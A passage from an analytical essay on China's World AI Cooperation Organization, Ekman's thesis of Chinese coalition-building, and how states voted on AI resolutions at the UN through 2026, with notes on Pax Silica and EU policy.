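Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025. Basu described the proposal as "light on logistical and administrative details", and there was no treaty to sign until a year later. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed it on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi announced the organisation the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.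 The state broadcaster CGTN used Ekman's chosen phrase in a headline, *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026).

Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 16 members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Some, such as Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Venezuela, reliably support China. But Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa, which also have close ties with Western countries, joined too. India's World observed that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was a member and that none was likely to join. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not members either, although all three belong to BRICS.

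WAICO has fewer than half as many members as the group of friends on AI, as one would expect of a body that charges fees. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. More than twenty of them signed the treaty two months later, so that judgement is out of date. But he is still right on the broader point that many of these governments use Chinese AI and attend Chinese seminars without adopting China's view of how states should control technology.

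The treaty asks little of them. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, gives a detailed account of its terms. Membership is open to every state, without criteria. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and a secretariat does the daily work. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to do the following:

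- match countries that need AI with members that can supply it
- help members build up their skills and capacity
- coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards
- promote joint research and open-source AI
- support global governance of AI in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the council may take each member's level of development into account. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and others if the council approves. It may earn revenue from its projects as well. A member can leave with a year's notice.

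Chinese officials stressed that membership in WAICO would do little to limit a country's freedom of action. It would not affect cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Ekman found the same offer in China's partnerships, but here it comes in a treaty. Because the treaty requires fees and attendance but not loyalty among members, WAICO is closer than it first appears to the coalition without treaties that she describes.

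At the July conference Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, as Fortune (2026) reported. The GSI paper had offered the same number of security training places over the same period, so the figure looks more like a template than an estimate of need. If the places were shared equally among the members of the Group of 77, each country would get fewer than eight a year. Xi also offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings, and promised more cooperation with African, Arab, Latin American and South-East Asian regional organisations. China could have kept these promises without a new organisation.

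WAICO has done little in public since then. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China ratified the treaty on 6 November. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that three days later China's foreign ministry said it was the first country to ratify and that WAICO, now with 38 founding members, was still being prepared. The treaty takes effect only after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

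In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026), Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a central European think tank, wrote that WAICO mostly looked like a "container" for things China was already doing with individual countries. She thought its vagueness was typical of recent Chinese initiatives, and she expected WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Her account fits Ekman's thesis closely, and she seems to have reached it independently. But WAICO was less than a month old when she wrote, and most new international organisations have achieved little by that age.

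### Is there safety in it?

Some researchers think the content deserves more attention than Ekman's thesis would give it. Huang found that much of the 2023 text resembled British, American and EU proposals, especially on risk-based testing, human control and misuse by terrorists. He thought these parts were more concrete than China's earlier statements on ethics and therefore a better basis for cooperation. China could also draw on its domestic rules. It had already created an auditing system and a database of AI incidents, although Huang adds that one of their purposes was to control information.

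*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further. MIRI is an American non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The memo quotes Xi's speech at the July 2026 conference, which called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also cites his agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and the founding of a Chinese AI safety institute in June 2025. MIRI collected these examples to show that cooperation is possible and left out less encouraging ones. Still, an agreement about nuclear weapons is hard to explain as an attempt to win votes from developing countries.

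The paragraphs on testing, human control and terrorism support this reading best. Those on sovereignty, equal rights and exclusive groups fit Ekman's thesis better, since they answer Chinese grievances and appeal to the governments whose support China wants. The proposal for a UN institution could support either, because a government might want a global body if it worried about dangerous AI or if it expected a majority there. WAICO complicates the cooperative reading of this proposal, because China set it up as an independent organisation outside the UN.

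Part of the dispute depends on the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". Huang noticed that the official English text of 2023 used "security" where earlier ones had used "safety". The same word appears in the Chinese name of the GSI, and Ekman argues that the Communist Party's main security concern is political. A Chinese official who calls for *anquan* in AI may want to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, or from helping someone organise a protest. Western negotiators who mean to endorse only the first aim could end up endorsing both.

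China's signature on a text is weak evidence of what it will do. In 2021 it signed a UNESCO declaration on AI that called for an end to mass surveillance, and Huang notes that the declaration would have banned China's own practices. But Ekman's thesis can hold even if the safety language is sincere. Chinese leaders could fear losing control of AI and also see that a text about it helps them gather friends.

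WAICO's council may eventually provide better evidence. Magliveras lists six tasks for it, which include coordinating rules and technical standards but not testing AI models or reporting accidents. Blablová thinks the organisation could make AI safer if it led to stricter testing, because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. A common test that Chinese companies also had to pass would give WAICO substantial content. If the council mainly organises courses and prepares joint positions for UN debates, Ekman's account of the GSI will also apply to WAICO.

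## Two camps and an undecided middle: the test of AI governance

If WAICO's members voted together at the UN, they would strengthen one of two competing core groups that Ekman described in 2022. The Western core includes the United States, the EU's member states, Canada, Australia and South Korea. The China-Russia core has about 20 "hardcore" supporters, made up of most of the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter and other undemocratic states, such as Saudi Arabia, that often side with Beijing and Moscow on human rights. Ekman placed about half of the UN's members between the two cores. These countries decide issue by issue and resist pressure to join either side. India, for example, agrees with the United States about the Belt and Road but can look closer to China and Russia on human rights.

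These figures are rough. If half the UN is in the middle and about 20 states are in the China-Russia core, that leaves about 75 for the Western core. Only 50 states signed the most widely signed statement against China on Xinjiang, so the middle is probably larger than Ekman thought. She expected both cores to recruit from the middle. AI is a good test of this, because few governments had a settled position on it in 2022.

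### Ekman's fictional 2027

Ekman ends her paper with a scenario for 2027. She calls it fictitious, but she based it on her expectation that Xi and Putin would both still be in power and that the war in Ukraine would speed up the formation of coalitions.

In the scenario, governments now vote at the UN to avoid offending their main partner, and pressure from both sides has shrunk the undecided middle. China and Russia jointly promote new norms on cybersecurity and AI, as they promised in their February 2022 statement.

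Technology has split as well. Each camp has its own mobile networks, undersea cables and satellites, which do not work with the other's. Users of Huawei, WeChat and Baidu form one online community, and users of Apple, WhatsApp and Google form another. The EU relies mainly on European, American and South Korean equipment, while its neighbours use mostly Chinese equipment. The United States and the EU have grown closer and jointly finance digital infrastructure abroad.

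### Who voted with whom

The first UN resolutions on AI did not divide states this way. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The resolution called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. More than 120 other states co-sponsored it (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024), including China (DW, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*, 2024).

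Less than four months later, on 1 July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the draft's list of co-sponsors, which included Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela, but also Egypt, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Qatar. No Western country was on that list, though the United States had become a co-sponsor by the time of adoption, as Bloomberg (2024) reported. The UN's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) records that the resolution passed without a vote. China's foreign ministry counted more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Zhao (2024), in *UN adopts AI cooperation resolution proposed by China*.

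Neither resolution is binding, and Bloomberg called the Chinese one largely symbolic. Each power gave up almost nothing by supporting the other's text, and refusing would have annoyed the developing countries that both were courting. The two resolutions therefore show that in 2024 neither side treated a vote on AI as a test of loyalty, though they do not disprove the rivalry. China's group of friends on AI capacity-building offers similar evidence. With eighty countries and UN entities, it is about four times the size of Ekman's China-Russia core, so many of its members must come from the undecided middle.

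In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, again by consensus. The speeches recorded in the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* differ mainly in emphasis. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted capacity-building and full participation for developing countries in shaping the rules. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

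The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Another 72 states did not vote, so the result is stronger evidence of American isolation than of enthusiasm for the panel.

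The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part only at working level and that its delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU warned of a race to the bottom. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies and researchers, put safety first. China has built its AI diplomacy around capacity-building, which helps explain why governments in the middle welcome its offers.

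Votes on military AI divide states differently again. In autumn 2024 a UN committee approved a Dutch and South Korean text that asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists only Russia and North Korea as opponents. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. Most of these eight states belong to Ekman's China-Russia core, so she identified the right states, but few followed Russia. Six of the Charter group's 17 founding states, including Russia but not China, voted against or abstained.

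A year later the United States joined the opponents of a similar text, a change that Klare (2025) highlighted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records two more votes from the same day in December 2025. Russia and the United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Russia, the United States, France and Britain all voted against a resolution on keeping human control over nuclear command systems. All four have nuclear weapons, which probably mattered more than which camp they belonged to.

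India behaved much as Ekman would have expected. It voted for the military text as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs. The delegation explained in *India's Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) that India does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Opponents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe AI (US draft) | No vote | None | Mishra |
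| July 2024 | AI capacity-building (Chinese draft) | No vote | None | UN General Assembly |
| Autumn 2024, committee | Military AI | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia | United Nations |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No vote | None | United Nations |
| December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | United Nations |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | The same five, plus Argentina, Britain, Central African Republic, France | United Nations |
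| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | United Nations |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States | United Nations |
| November 2026, committee | Civilian AI governance (Russian draft) | 79–57–47 | 57 states, after US and EU objections | EconoTimes |

Only the last vote in the table resembles Ekman's scenario. In late November 2026, Russia proposed a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI. A UN committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN count reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) gives 42 abstentions. It also quotes Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, who accused Western states of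 trying to stop the text and said its supporters wanted a digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations.

According to Kommersant, the draft requires states to respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution of 2024 used very similar language, and every state accepted it. The EU had also welcomed the UN's new AI bodies only months before the vote. So some governments were probably voting on Russia as much as on AI, which is what Ekman meant by a loyalty test. But the draft was not the joint Chinese-Russian project of her scenario, since the co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

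The vote does not show that the middle has shrunk. By the UN's count, 57 states abstained or stayed away, and many of the 79 supporters must also have come from the middle, because the China-Russia core is far smaller. A government that decides issue by issue will sometimes vote with Russia. The middle shrinks only if the same governments keep choosing the same side, and on AI they have not. Nine months before the Russian draft, European and developing countries voted together to appoint the panel, against the United States.

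### Two clubs with overlapping guests

The camps are easier to see outside the UN. In December 2025 the American government launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, 24 governments and organisations had signed its non-binding declaration, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina. WAICO followed three weeks later and now has 38 founding members, none of them Western. The launch of two rival groups for the same technology within eight months is the best evidence for Ekman's account.

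Pax Silica and WAICO together include at most 61 states, less than a third of the UN, although the EU's signature indirectly brings in the EU's other member states. The two groups also do different things, so a government could want both. Pax Silica is about who makes and ships the hardware, and its first practical project is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. WAICO is mainly about access to AI for countries that cannot build it.

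Several governments have in fact worked with both sides:

- Kazakhstan, an early supporter of the GSI and of China's AI resolution, joined Pax Silica in June 2026.
- Georgia associated itself with the EU's statement on the scientific panel in February 2026, and is now a member of WAICO.
- Brazil and Kenya joined WAICO in the same summer that they attended the G7 summit as France's guests.
- Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica, but Costa Rica had helped to negotiate the resolution that created the UN's AI bodies, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva meeting. The United States objected to both bodies.

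The two leading powers also deal with each other directly. In November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced China's AI initiative, China joined the United States and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a British summit. In September 2026 Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Such talks are compatible with the idea of two camps, since Washington and Moscow negotiated about nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War while each led an alliance. But they give undecided governments less reason to choose, because a government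 can hardly be called disloyal for talking to a power its own patron is negotiating with.

The predicted split in technology has gone least far in AI software. American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have adopted Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, because they are cheap and easy to adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained about this in November 2026. In Ekman's scenario, people on one side cannot use the other side's products, but a downloaded model works on either side's computers. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, so Washington may yet create a split by law.

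There are also signs of common standards. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese state research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models. This also fits what Ekman calls institutional bridging, because it would bring Chinese testing methods into an existing UN forum. But a government that wanted incompatible standards would have little reason to make such an invitation.

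### A rival coalition and a divided West

The least accurate part of the scenario concerns the West. Ekman imagined that the Western cooperation of the Biden years would deepen until 2027. Instead, most of America's allies opposed it in the vote on the UN panel, and the United States took the same side as Russia and North Korea on military AI. The allies and the United States still cooperate where their material interests coincide, as in Pax Silica, and when Russia sponsors a text.

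Ekman has since recognised this strain, telling the French magazine L'Express that it was unrealistic to expect the United States and Europe to agree on China while Trump was president. She added that China was "rapidly building a coalition of openly anti-Western countries", according to the EUISS. In the institute's summary of her remarks to the news agency AFP, she said China was building "a rival coalition of countries" while the G7 hesitated. She also thought China was gradually giving up its strategic ambiguity, having sided quite clearly with Russia and Iran.

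This changes her argument, which had counted ambiguity as one of the coalition's strengths. If China openly takes sides, it might keep Iran and Belarus but would find it harder to attract Brazil or Kenya. "Openly anti-Western" describes the China-Russia core well enough, but not most of WAICO's members or the eighty participants in the group of friends on AI.

An EUISS commentary published before the G7 summit of June 2026 makes a more careful version of the case, describing "two rival coalition-building projects", one established and under strain, the other informal and growing. It acknowledges that the divide is "far from absolute" and that many countries want to stay non-aligned, but argues that a growing number are taking part in the Chinese project "whether consciously or not". That phrase makes the thesis too easy to confirm, because if a government can belong to a coalition without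 knowing it, attending any seminar or signing any document counts as evidence of membership. Kazakhstan would then belong to both coalitions at once. Governments' choices when the two sides' demands conflict are better evidence, but such conflicts have been rare on AI.

The commentary is more persuasive on AI's place in Chinese-Russian relations. It notes that the joint declaration from Putin's 2026 visit to China covered AI governance and technical standards. So the two governments keep promising to cooperate on AI norms, as they did in 2022, but their votes on military AI suggest they have not yet agreed on what those norms should be.

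### What Europe should offer

In 2022 Ekman wanted the EU to study China's diplomatic template and to seek support beyond the "like-minded" countries that already agree with the EU, accepting that some partners want to stay ambiguous about China and the United States. She also wanted the EU to offer developing countries telecommunications networks and technical norms that are competitive and work with other suppliers' equipment. Global Gateway, the EU's plan to mobilise up to €300 billion of investment abroad between 2021 and 2027, would fund this.

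She doubted that investment alone would be enough. She wanted more diplomats and money for work at the UN, so that the EU could approach many governments in a short time. The EU is poorly placed to do this because its 27 members first have to negotiate a common position.

The EU has since been most active with the countries that Ekman said were not enough. It formed digital partnerships covering AI and other subjects with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada in 2022 and 2023, and it joined Pax Silica in 2026. These agreements may help research and chip supply, but they win the EU few new votes at the UN. The EU has also postponed its AI law's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, which makes it harder to present the law as a finished model for others.

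France came closer to following her advice when it invited India, Brazil, Kenya, Egypt and South Korea to the G7 summit at Évian. The EUISS commentary had urged the G7 to use the meeting to launch an ambitious agenda of AI norms. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders agreed on commitments about children's safety, including on chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age. But their texts did not mention the G7's own framework for reporting on AI risks, which their ministers had updated a month earlier.

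Individual EU members have found partners in the middle. Spain negotiated the resolution on the UN's AI bodies with Costa Rica, and Estonia chaired the Geneva meeting with El Salvador. The EU as a whole has a narrower following. When it welcomed the scientific panel in February 2026, it spoke for 15 countries besides its members, according to the United Nations. These were mostly European neighbours, along with Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. None was from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. At the same meeting, Uruguay spoke for the developing countries on behalf of "the Group of 77 and China", as that group's speakers usually do.
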